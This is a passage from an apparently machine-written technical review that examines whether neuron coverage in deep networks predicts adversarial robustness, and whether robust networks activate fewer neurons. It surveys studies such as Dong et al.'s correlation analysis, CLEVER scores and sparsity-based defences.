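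The same rescaling works in networks of any depth. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule, in which each hidden neuron can have its own positive factor. The rule multiplies each weight by the factor of the neuron it enters and divides it by the factor of the neuron it leaves. It also multiplies each neuron's bias by that neuron's factor.

Rescaling can also distort an earlier proposed predictor, the flatness of the region where training ends. Many researchers suspected that networks do better on new data if small changes to their trained weights barely increase the error. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that rescaling can make a standard measure of sharpness arbitrarily large without changing any predictions.

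### The same coverage with different robustness

Hidden-layer outputs depend only on the input and the weights up to that layer. Changing only the output weights can therefore completely change a network's robustness while leaving its hidden-layer coverage the same, whatever threshold or scaling is used.

Two toy networks, P and Q, each take two pixel values as input and have two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 outputs the first pixel's value, and neuron 2 outputs the second's. A car image has pixel values (1, 0.2), and a face image has (0, 0.1). P classifies an image as a car if neuron 1 exceeds 0.5, and Q does so if neuron 2 exceeds 0.15. Both networks classify both images correctly.

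| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights and constant | 1, 0, −0.5 | 0, 1, −0.15 |
| Hidden-layer coverage at $t = 0$ | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Hidden-layer coverage at $t = 0.5$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 100% |

The attack may change each pixel by up to 0.1. On P, neuron 1 stays at 0.9 or more for the car and at 0.1 or less for the face, so no allowed change succeeds. On Q, lowering the car's second pixel to 0.1 and raising the face's second pixel to 0.2 reverses both answers. The result is the same when the zero output weights are replaced with 0.01, so it does not depend on a neuron that one network ignores.

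The successful attacks on Q also activate no neuron that was off for the original image. They are an example of what Li and colleagues warned about in 2019, adversarial inputs among states that tests have already covered.

Braun and colleagues prove that in two-layer linear networks, neither the hidden outputs nor the function the network computes determines the other. They also altered the weights of a ReLU digit classifier until its hidden outputs for 1,024 training images, taken together, resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

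### Neurons that respond to several things

These constructions treat neurons as numbers and ignore what they respond to. Pei and colleagues justified coverage partly by what neurons represent. They cited research suggesting that each neuron tends to extract a specific feature on its own, without collaborating with others. If that were so, covering a neuron would mean testing one identifiable part of the network's logic. (They concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property.)

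Harel-Canada and colleagues doubt that neurons are the right units for understanding a network, pointing to visualisations of neurons that respond to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars. A photograph of a cat would cover such a neuron, so a tester relying on coverage would then have no reason to try a photograph of a car, even if the network handles cars badly.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the mixing of features within neurons to a shortage of neurons. A network that represents more features than it has neurons spreads each feature over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features. The same layer can also contain neurons that represent only one feature, perhaps for the most important or frequent features. If so, coverage is most meaningful for common features, which ordinary tests would probably activate anyway.

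The objection is more serious at some thresholds than others. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons in language models with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a layer with only a few units active at a time. A neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as a transcoder feature's, but its activations over the full range were more mixed. This suggests that mixing is worst near $t = 0$, where weak activations count. Raising the threshold should help, though very few neurons then count as covered.

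Some concepts may also have no neuron of their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase, compared with almost none for the best neuron.

Individual neurons can still be meaningful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Covering a neuron is therefore some, though often weak, evidence that a test has exercised a particular computation.

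### Combinations of neurons

Even if every neuron detected exactly one feature, coverage would still ignore which neurons activate together. A single input that activates every neuron gives full coverage, even though $n$ neurons have $2^n$ possible patterns if each is either on or off. LeNet-5's 268 neurons have about $5 \times 10^{80}$ patterns, although many of these may be impossible to produce.

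Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single image containing both covers both neurons, so testing a vehicle alone, a sign alone or an empty road would not increase coverage. Branch coverage in ordinary software is stricter, because it requires tests for both outcomes of each condition.

The reverse problem undermines DeepXplore's own example, in which a clown's red nose makes the network classify the image as a car. A face with an ordinary nose activates the nose neuron, and a red car activates the red neuron. Both neurons then count as covered, even though no test included a red nose.

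Real networks do rely on groups of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched the language model Llama-3.1-8B for groups that work together on many different texts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Switching off any one of them did almost no damage, but switching off several began to disrupt the prediction. Switching off all six substantially changed the model's predictions on most of the sentences tested, while switching off six random neurons usually had little effect. Coverage counts the six separately, so it cannot record whether they were active together.

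This evidence is limited because the groups Shilov and colleagues found explained even one layer's contribution for only 10.3% of new texts. The rest may depend on larger groups or ones the search missed.

In one response, *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) counts the on-off combinations of small sets of neurons within a layer. Four neurons form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 in total. In the running example, A activates neurons 1 and 3 while B activates neurons 1 and 2. Together they reach a neuron coverage of 3/4 but a pair coverage of only 11/24. No pair goes through all four combinations, so pair coverage is 0/6 if only complete pairs count.

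*Testing Deep Neural Networks* instead relates neurons in neighbouring layers. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) explains that this approach treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as the conditions for that decision. It adds that on-off conditions can't capture every interaction, because neuron outputs are continuous.

*NPC* (2022), which proposes a measure based on paths through the network, notes that a coarse criterion can miss some of a network's decision logic, while a very fine one needs a huge number of inputs. It also points out that nobody knows whether activating one more neuron triggers any new decision-making behaviour. The earlier constructions also work against measures that count combinations of neuron states. A dead neuron is never on, so every pair that includes it has two on/off combinations that no test can produce. Adding dead neurons therefore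 lowers pair coverage without changing the function the network computes.

### Features that the network never learned

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high coverage may only show that the test data share the training data's biases. Better ways of counting activations cannot solve this problem, because coverage concerns the features that a network learned, and distribution shift may make other features matter.

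A network trained only on roads at noon may have no neuron that responds to oncoming headlights. A test suite of noon photographs could activate every neuron in the network without showing whether it works at night. Code coverage has the same limitation, since tests can run every line of a program without revealing that the programmer forgot a case.

### The reply from typical trained networks

The best reply to these counterexamples is that they are valid but matter little in practice. Nobody trains a network to defeat a coverage measure. Networks with the same architecture have the same number of neurons, and ordinary training is unlikely to scale up one network's activations tenfold but not another's. Coverage and robustness might still be correlated among networks that share an architecture and training recipe.

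In research on sharpness, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to weight rescaling as desirable but not necessary in a predictor, partly because rescaling is only one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function.

The reply is sound, but it defends a weaker claim than the original idea. A correlation of this kind would hold for a particular recipe and could disappear when the recipe changes. For example, engineers often remove dead neurons to make a network smaller, which would raise the coverage of the eight-neuron network above from 3/8 back to 3/4 without making it more robust. The reply also fails once somebody trains for coverage, because training could then raise the neurons' constants until most of the neurons are always on.

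A correlation between coverage and robustness would be useful only if it appeared across many networks trained the same way, which is hard to test. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights may be almost equally robust, which leaves little to predict. Mixing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones adds variation, but coverage might then only indicate which training method was used. The correlation should therefore also hold within each group.

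The correlation between coverage and robustness should keep the same sign across reasonable activation thresholds, or researchers should fix the threshold before they measure robustness. There is reason to worry that the sign is unstable. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that the correlation between coverage and attack success differed in strength and direction even between FCNet5 and FCNet10, two digit classifiers of similar design, though their study compared test suites rather than networks.

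Finally, coverage should predict the robustness of networks that were not used to find the correlation, and do so better than measures that are easier to compute, such as accuracy on ordinary test data or average activation density. A developer could then use coverage to choose between networks trained the same way.

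## Comparisons of coverage and adversarial robustness across trained models

*An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the largest direct test of whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. Dong and colleagues first posted the study in 2019, with the same results. It compares 100 image classifiers and took more than 6,100 GPU hours. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one measure of robustness and no significant correlation with the other.

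### The hundred networks

Dong and colleagues first trained 25 "seed" networks from four architecture families, 14 on MNIST digits and 11 on CIFAR-10 photographs. VGG networks stack plain convolutional layers, ResNets add connections that skip layers, and GoogLeNets run filters of several sizes side by side. The fourth family, LeNet, is small and old, and they used it only on MNIST.

They then attacked each seed network with the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and JSMA, which changes the few pixels that most influence the network's answer. For each attack, they added the successful adversarial inputs to the training data and retrained the network. This produced 75 retrained networks, which together with the seed networks made 56 digit classifiers and 44 photograph classifiers. The retraining was weaker than standard adversarial training because it used a fixed set of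 adversarial inputs aimed at the seed network, whereas standard training keeps generating new attacks against the network as it learns.

For each dataset, Dong and colleagues evaluated every network on the same original test set of 10,000 images. They measured neuron coverage, the DeepGauge criteria and two "surprise" measures, which score how much an input's activations differ from those of the training data.

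### The Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score

A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The global Lipschitz constant limits how much a network can stretch the difference between any two inputs, and a smaller one means a more stable network. Dong and colleagues calculate it layer by layer, which in a plain network means multiplying the maximum stretch of each layer. The result is an upper limit on the constant, possibly far above its true value.

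CLEVER looks at the neighbourhood of one input at a time. Suppose the network gives input $x_0$ the label $c$. For any other label $j$, the lead of $c$ over $j$ is $f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0)$. If that lead can shrink at a rate of at most $L_j$ near $x_0$, an attacker needs a change of at least

$$\min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0)}{L_j}$$

to alter the answer, as long as the change stays within the neighbourhood. Finding $L_j$ exactly would mean checking the gradient of the lead at every point there. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced CLEVER, instead samples points and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient from the sample. A higher CLEVER score means a more robust network, whereas a higher Lipschitz constant means a less robust one.

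The two measures behave very differently on the toy networks P and Q from the previous section. P's score for "car" is one pixel's value minus 0.5, and Q's is the other pixel's value minus 0.15. Neither score can change faster than the pixels do, so both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1. On both images, P's score is 0.5 away from zero and Q's is 0.05 away. Dividing these distances by the Lipschitz constant gives CLEVER ratios of 0.5 for P and 0.05 for Q, which correctly identify Q as the network that a change of 0.1 per pixel can fool.

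Another weakness of the layer-by-layer constant is that it can grow quickly with depth. If every layer could at most double a difference, the constant would be $2^{11}$, or 2,048, for an 11-layer network and $2^{19}$, or 524,288, for a 19-layer one. Rescaling weights can also change it. Multiplying the incoming weight of Q's unused neuron by 10 raises the constant from 1 to 10 without changing any answer. A missing correlation with this measure is therefore weak evidence about robustness either way, and the CLEVER results deserve more attention.

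### What the correlations were

Dong and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, which compares networks two at a time. A pair is concordant if the network with higher coverage also has the higher CLEVER score, and discordant if it has the lower one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The $\tau$ between neuron coverage and CLEVER ranged from −0.16 to −0.29 over the two datasets and three ways of measuring the size of a change. This means the network with higher coverage in a pair had the lower CLEVER score about 58% to 65% of the time. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant on either dataset.

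On the digits, no other coverage measure correlated significantly with either robustness measure. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and one of the surprise measures correlated negatively with CLEVER. The only positive correlation, between strong neuron activation coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10, was weak. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations gave similar results.

Dong and colleagues also asked whether retraining on inputs that raise coverage makes a network more robust. Changes in coverage did not correlate significantly with changes in either robustness measure, except for a negative correlation between top-k coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10. However, they measured the change in coverage between the original test set and that set plus the adversarial inputs, not between the old and new networks on the same images, so it partly reflects how many inputs each attack added.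 The paper also describes the subtraction as original minus enlarged, which, taken literally, would reverse the sign of the one significant result.

On CIFAR-10, gains in CLEVER correlated moderately with how well retraining preserved or improved the network's ordinary accuracy. The analysis could therefore detect some relationships, which makes it harder to attribute the coverage results to noise in the robustness measure. However, the same correlation did not appear on the digits.

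### Pooled architectures and related networks

The main correlations pool all the architectures trained on a dataset. This can hide a relationship or even reverse it, as in an invented example with two families of three networks:

| Family | Neuron coverage | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 65%, 70% | 40%, 45%, 50% |
| B | 80%, 85%, 90% | 20%, 25%, 30% |

Within each family, accuracy always rises with coverage, so $\tau$ is 1. Pooling the six networks gives 6 concordant pairs within families and 9 discordant pairs between families, so $\tau$ is −0.2, close to what Dong and colleagues found. There is no evidence that their data have this structure, but a pooled correlation can't rule it out.

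Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis for each family. The LeNet and VGG results agreed, but GoogLeNets often had correlations of the opposite sign, especially between properties of the attacks and gains in robustness. Dong and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet's wider layers may be responsible. The way they calculated CLEVER scores may also have contributed. CLEVER was so slow on GoogLeNets (12 hours for one score on the largest) that they used only 50 images and a smaller sample of gradients for that family. They also tested only three GoogLeNet designs, which is very few for establishing a separate pattern.

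The 100 networks are not 100 independent observations either. Each seed network and its three retrained versions share an architecture and most of their training data, and probably resemble each other in coverage. By the usual formula, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires a $\tau$ of about 0.18 in size for 56 independent networks and 0.20 for 44. The weakest reported value, −0.16, falls short of both. If each group of four counted as a single observation, the requirement would be roughly 0.4 for the digits and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and none of the neuron coverage results would meet it. The right figure lies somewhere in between, so the negative correlation may well be chance. (It would at least fit with evidence that robust networks activate fewer neurons on each input.)

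### Thresholds and misleading gradients

Dong and colleagues used the default settings of the original papers, but *DeepXplore* has no single default threshold for neuron coverage. With 10,000 test images, coverage at a low threshold is also likely to be near saturation, so it would mostly measure how many neurons almost never activate. Dong and colleagues similarly suggest that the criteria may be too easy to satisfy to separate robust networks from fragile ones.

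Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that CLEVER's estimate of a lower bound may not be a lower bound. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines gradient masking as a condition in which a network's gradients don't help find adversarial inputs, although such inputs still exist. Suppose a network's score is almost flat around an image and then drops steeply within a thin band. Random samples will mostly miss the band, so CLEVER will underestimate the largest gradient and overestimate the change that an attacker needs.

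*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapts the score to networks that apply a non-differentiable transformation to their inputs, a common source of gradient masking. The method replaces the transformation's gradient with an approximation, which doesn't obviously help when the masking comes from the learned weights. Training against single-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method can produce that kind of masking, because the network can learn to make its gradients misleading. The danger is probably smaller for Dong and colleagues' networks because the researchers retrained them on fixed inputs designed to attack an earlier network, but they did not check CLEVER against accuracy under a strong new attack.

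The published version adds the further caveat that some adversarial inputs become harmless when their decimal pixel values are rounded to the whole numbers that image files store. This could affect the retraining data and the attack measures, but not the coverage of the original test set.

Despite all this, the study is evidence against the original expectation. Correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 are hard to reconcile with a strong positive correlation across this mix of networks, even on the pessimistic count of independent observations. The results give a developer choosing between a VGG and a ResNet for small images no reason to prefer the one with higher coverage. But the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation within one architecture or at a well-chosen threshold. The results also don't cover distribution shifts such as fog or a new camera, because both robustness measures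 concern small changes to an input. The abstract's claim that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness is too strong, because it is a causal claim and testing it requires an experiment on training.

### Later comparisons

A study that measured coverage on a fixed test suite and accuracy under a strong attack, across many networks of one architecture, would settle the question, but nobody appears to have since published one. Guo and colleagues found 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025, and only two of them, including Dong and colleagues' study, correlate coverage with model robustness.

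The other is by Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. They started with eight networks that classify digits, CIFAR-10 photographs or house numbers. For each network, they added 250 adversarial images to the training set ten times, choosing the images that raised coverage most, and retrained the network each time. They measured the attack success rate directly, which avoids CLEVER's problems, and calculated Kendall's $\tau$ across all the trained networks.

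| Activation threshold | Correlation between neuron coverage and attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 |

A positive value here means higher coverage went with *lower* robustness. The relationship is weak throughout, and its sign depends on the threshold, so a researcher who tried only one threshold could have reported that higher coverage goes with either higher or lower robustness.

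However, Yan and colleagues measured the coverage of growing training sets, not of a fixed test suite. Their correlation also pools different architectures and datasets. The original training data for LeNet-1, one of the digit classifiers, already covered every neuron at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, so adding images could not raise its coverage. Any correlation at those thresholds must come from the other networks or from differences between networks.

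Dong and colleagues' networks may have differed too little in robustness for any predictor to succeed. When Yan and colleagues retrained networks on a fixed batch of coverage-guided inputs, nearly all of them still had an accuracy of about 0% under projected gradient descent. Retraining on fixed inputs from other attacks may well leave networks similarly fragile. If so, Dong and colleagues were trying to predict differences in CLEVER among networks that a strong attack defeats almost completely.

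The 2025 paper *NCCR* comes closer to the right design, but it tests sensitivity to noise rather than coverage. For each of two datasets, it compares three networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and two trained against projected gradient descent. Under that attack, the CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 0%, 47.19% and 47.32%. The paper's score, which measures how much neuron outputs change when random noise is added to an image, was clearly highest for the normally trained network. That makes sense, but with three networks the score may only reflect whether a network had adversarial training. Researchers have also held the architecture fixed by comparing checkpoints from a single training run, but they used NAC rather than ordinary neuron coverage.

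Two other recent studies vary the inputs used for retraining. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, moved from small images to photographs of crowds, in which a network detects people. Retraining the network on altered images that had sharply reduced its performance made it more robust, but they found no added benefit from requiring that the images also raise coverage. *FuzzInsight* (2026) retrained networks on inputs generated under different coverage criteria and found that accuracy on held-out inputs of the same kind differed only slightly between criteria. Neither study correlates coverage with robustness across independently trained networks.

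## Evidence that robust networks activate fewer neurons

A rival hypothesis is that robust networks have a low activation density (each input activates only a small share of their neurons). The weak negative correlation that Dong and colleagues found between coverage and robustness doesn't necessarily support this hypothesis, because they measured coverage over 10,000 images. Coverage can be high even when density is low, since different images can activate different neurons.

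The hypothesis also combines three questions that need different evidence: whether training a network to be robust makes its activations sparser, whether forcing activations to be sparse makes a network robust, and whether adversarial inputs activate more neurons than ordinary inputs do.

### Low density with full coverage

Adding inputs raises a network's expected coverage, by the earlier formula for independent inputs, but not its average density. Suppose one network has 100 neurons that each activate on 3% of inputs, while a second has 30 neurons that activate on every input and 70 that never activate.

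| | Average density | Expected coverage, 10 inputs | Expected coverage, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Second network | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The first network has a tenth of the second's density but about three times its coverage over 100 inputs. If the first network were also more robust, both low density and high coverage would have predicted that.

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found much the same pattern in transformers. In T5-Base, a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) activated on average about 3% of the ReLU neurons between the attention layers, compared with about 50% before training. In a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, the figure was 6.3%. The researchers then ran 409,600 tokens through T5 and counted how often each neuron in the first layer of these neurons activated. About 93.5% of the neurons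 activated on less than 10% of the tokens, but even the least active neuron activated on about 0.001% of them, or roughly four tokens. Coverage of that layer at $t = 0$ was therefore 100%, and the other layers behaved similarly.

These densities are per token, and a whole text would activate a much larger share of the neurons.

Low density alone does not show that a network is robust. When Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer on images with completely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Those labels gave the network nothing to learn that would help it classify new images, let alone noisy or adversarial ones. Adding dead neurons also artificially lowers both density and coverage.

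### The argument from flat minima

In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) explain why sparsity and robustness might be connected. They start from the common view that training on random batches of data tends to end in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely increase the error. Changing an early layer's weights changes the values it passes on, so if the error barely increases, the later layers must be tolerating small changes in the values they receive. Peng and colleagues call this tolerance implicit adversarial robustness and measure it by the gradient of the error with respect to those hidden values, where a smaller gradient means more tolerance.

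The next step is to ask how a layer can make that gradient small. Suppose neuron $i$ has incoming weights $k_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$, and $g$ is the gradient of the error at the point where the neurons' contributions are added up. The gradient that passes back through the neurons is then

$$\sum_{i \text{ active}} k_i\,(v_i \cdot g)$$

The slope of ReLU is 0 when a neuron is off and 1 when it is on, so switching neurons off removes terms from the sum, which tends to shrink it.

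The sum could also be small because the weights are small, or because $g$ points in directions that the weights barely transmit. Peng and colleagues argue against the first possibility by citing evidence that weights tend to grow during training. They argue against the second by reporting that, in a vision transformer and T5, most of the non-zero eigenvalues of the relevant matrix stayed within a factor of 100 of each other for most of training. This limits how much the direction of $g$ can shrink the sum, but a factor of 100 still allows a large reduction.

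The argument also assumes that training reduces the measure of curvature used in the proofs, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the error's curvature in each weight). The main result for ordinary training covers fully connected networks with layer normalisation, which keeps each layer's values in a standard range. The version for transformers assumes that training also adds noise, for example by randomly switching off neurons. Peng and colleagues tested the theory by changing the architecture in ways that should increase sparsity, and found that sparsity increased by about 50% in training and at least 36% in testing. This supports their account of where sparsity comes from, but doesn't show that sparse networks resist attacks.

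Even if every step is right, the argument would show only that robustness to changes in weights and hidden values leads to sparsity. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that changes in weights disturb the hidden values in correlated ways, which cannot cover everything an attacker might do to an input. They expect this gap to be especially large in convolutional networks, where one small filter produces many outputs. Most networks in coverage research are convolutional. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026), which develops the same explanation, describes its link to adversarial robustness as "reverse and implicit".

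### Whether robust training makes activations sparser

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) provides early support for the hypothesis. It found that adversarially trained digit classifiers used only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$ from a pixel value $x$. The output is zero for every pixel below a cut-off, so small changes to a black background don't affect it. The robust networks would therefore have both low density and low coverage in this layer. But this method depends on digit images being mostly black and white, so it doesn't work for photographs.

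On photographs, the best evidence suggests that robust networks activate more neurons. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using ResNets of several depths and widths and a VGG network. The paper called a filter densely active on an image if at least 95% of its outputs across all positions exceeded a threshold, and counted the filters that were densely active on every image in the dataset. The adversarially trained networks had more of these filters in every architecture and dataset, and the number usually rose with the strength of the attacks used in training.

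A ReLU that is on for every input passes its input through unchanged, so Carletti and colleagues conclude that robust networks make less use of their non-linear parts. This doesn't contradict the formula above, because a network can also keep its gradients small through its weights. The number of always-active filters could also rise without raising average density, if the remaining filters became sparser. Still, this direct comparison of activations across many networks gives the opposite of what the sparsity hypothesis predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness requires switching neurons off.

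Recent papers that seem to favour the hypothesis measure something else:

- *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard and an adversarially trained transformer using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's values through a small number of active features. With the same number of features allowed, the reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model. The difference was consistent over three runs of the autoencoder, but it is small and says little about how many of the model's own neurons were active.
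- *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained toy models represent fewer features than standard ones. The comparison is limited to a range of input sparsity chosen because the effect is consistent there.
- *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes more of the gradient with respect to the *input pixels* close to zero. This happened when the attack limited the change to each pixel, but not when it limited the overall size of the change.

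### Which channels adversarial inputs activate

Density might matter in a different way if attacks succeed by activating neurons that ordinary inputs leave off. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) tested this on ResNet-18 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*. They averaged each of the 512 channels (filter outputs) near the end of the network over all positions, and counted a channel as active if its average exceeded 1% of the largest value among the channels. For one CIFAR-10 class at a time, they compared how often each channel was active on the original images and on versions altered by projected gradient descent.

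In the normally trained network, the altered images often activated channels that the originals rarely activated, and activated the originals' most common channels less often. Adversarial training made the two patterns more similar, although the altered images still activated some rarely activated channels. The general pattern persisted when Bai and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5% and 5%.

It is safer to say that adversarial inputs activate channels more evenly than to say that they activate more channels, which is a common summary. Suppose a class has four channels, and ordinary images always activate only the first two. If each adversarial image activates two channels at random, every channel is active about half the time. The density for each image is still 2/4, but the coverage of a large set rises from 2/4 to 4/4.

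Bai and colleagues' result also need not conflict with the finding in *DeepXplore* that adversarial inputs cover about as many neurons as ordinary ones, because they looked at one class at a time. An attack that makes a network mistake an aeroplane for a cat may activate channels that ordinary aeroplane images rarely activate but cat images routinely do. A test suite that includes ordinary cat images already covers those channels. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give some support to this explanation in *CIFS*, where they found that attacks on a normally trained network strengthened the channels that count against the correct label.

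A similar pattern occurs outside classification. *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression* (2021) recorded the range of each channel's activity in a compression network over 10,000 training images. Adversarial images pushed some channels well outside that range, especially channels that natural images activate weakly. Activity outside the range may help flag a suspicious input, but it doesn't imply that a network with lower activation density on ordinary inputs is harder to attack.

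### Whether imposed sparsity makes a network robust

The most direct test is to force a network to use fewer neurons. Li and colleagues did this with a vision transformer, keeping only the 128 largest outputs in each layer of 3,072 neurons and setting the rest to zero, so that at most about 4.2% of the neurons in a layer are active for each image patch. They trained this Top-128 network and an ordinary one on ImageNet, then tested both on images with three kinds of random noise, averaging the results over five levels of severity.

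| | Ordinary | Top-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy, Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy, impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy, shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Calibration error | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence in its predictions and how often they are right. The experiment is well designed for a causal claim because the two networks differ only in the cap. The cap barely reduced accuracy on the original images, but its gains were modest. Noise lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by more than 35 percentage points, and the cap recovered between 2 and 3 of them. The cap also helped when 80% of the training labels were wrong (30.80% accuracy against 25.35%), so it may work mainly by reducing how much the network memorises its training data. Li and colleagues did not report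 results for adversarial attacks.

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) had already tried nearly the same operation as a defence against attacks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, they replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero. They reported that their networks were more robust than ordinary ones in every case they tested. They explained that a tiny change to the input can change which neurons are among the $k$ largest, so the output jumps and the gradient becomes useless to an attacker. They did not attribute the robustness to sparse networks being inherently stable.

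Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They found that the network's error near each image consisted of many tiny plateaus, so an ordinary gradient described only the plateau where it was computed. They instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which revealed the overall slope. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the network with standard training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

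Adversarial training alone usually leaves a similar ResNet with over 40% accuracy under strong attacks of the same size, so the second figure shows that adding sparsity cancelled the benefit of that training. Tramèr and colleagues explain that adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds real weaknesses, and this defence hid those weaknesses from that attack too.

Bai and colleagues ran similar checks. A version that kept 20% of the outputs had an accuracy of 50.72% under ordinary projected gradient descent but 16.72% when the attack averaged its gradients. The accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, a defence that drops neurons at random but is more likely to keep those with large outputs, fell from 46.35% to 19.98% under an attack that allowed for the randomness. This objection doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' noise results, because random noise doesn't use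 gradients, but those results don't measure robustness to an attacker.

Bai and colleagues proposed a more selective method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS). A small extra classifier learns how much each channel matters to each class, and the network multiplies its channels by those weights. It uses the weights for the correct label during training and the weights for the extra classifier's predicted label during testing. Adding CAS to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks from 46.50% to 48.88%. Accuracy was only 44.20% with the extra classifier but no reweighting, so the reweighting seemed to matter.

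However, the gains shrank under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Adding CAS to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, gave the most impressive result, raising accuracy from 50.90% to 67.17% under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under AutoAttack, it raised accuracy only from 47.46% to 48.38%, which suggests that the first attack failed to find adversarial inputs that existed.

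Yan and colleagues then let the attacker choose how much to target the extra classifiers. Under their strongest attack, a ResNet-18 with CAS had 43.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.72% for adversarial training alone. On images of house numbers, the figures were 43.75% and 45.81%. Accuracy with CAS did not collapse as it had with k-winners-take-all, but probably only because adversarial training made the network robust.

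Their own method, CIFS, is the best remaining case for suppression, but its success is not good evidence that low density itself helps. CIFS estimates which channels support the network's two most likely labels and scales down the others, leaving most channels in the modified layers nearly inactive. It reached 48.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same kind of attack, 4 points better than adversarial training alone. However, CIFS selects channels by their contribution to the prediction, whereas a rule that keeps the largest outputs may keep the ones that an attack has inflated.

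Theory gives little more support. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, derive a limit on how fast a ReLU network's scores can change, with a factor for the active neurons in each layer. That factor equals 1 whenever at least one neuron in the layer is active, so the limit is the same whether 3% or 90% are active. Their experiments suggest that moderate sparsity improves robustness while too much harms it. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves robustness guarantees for some simple classifiers, but the sparsity is in the weights that extract features from the input, so each feature depends on fewer pixels.

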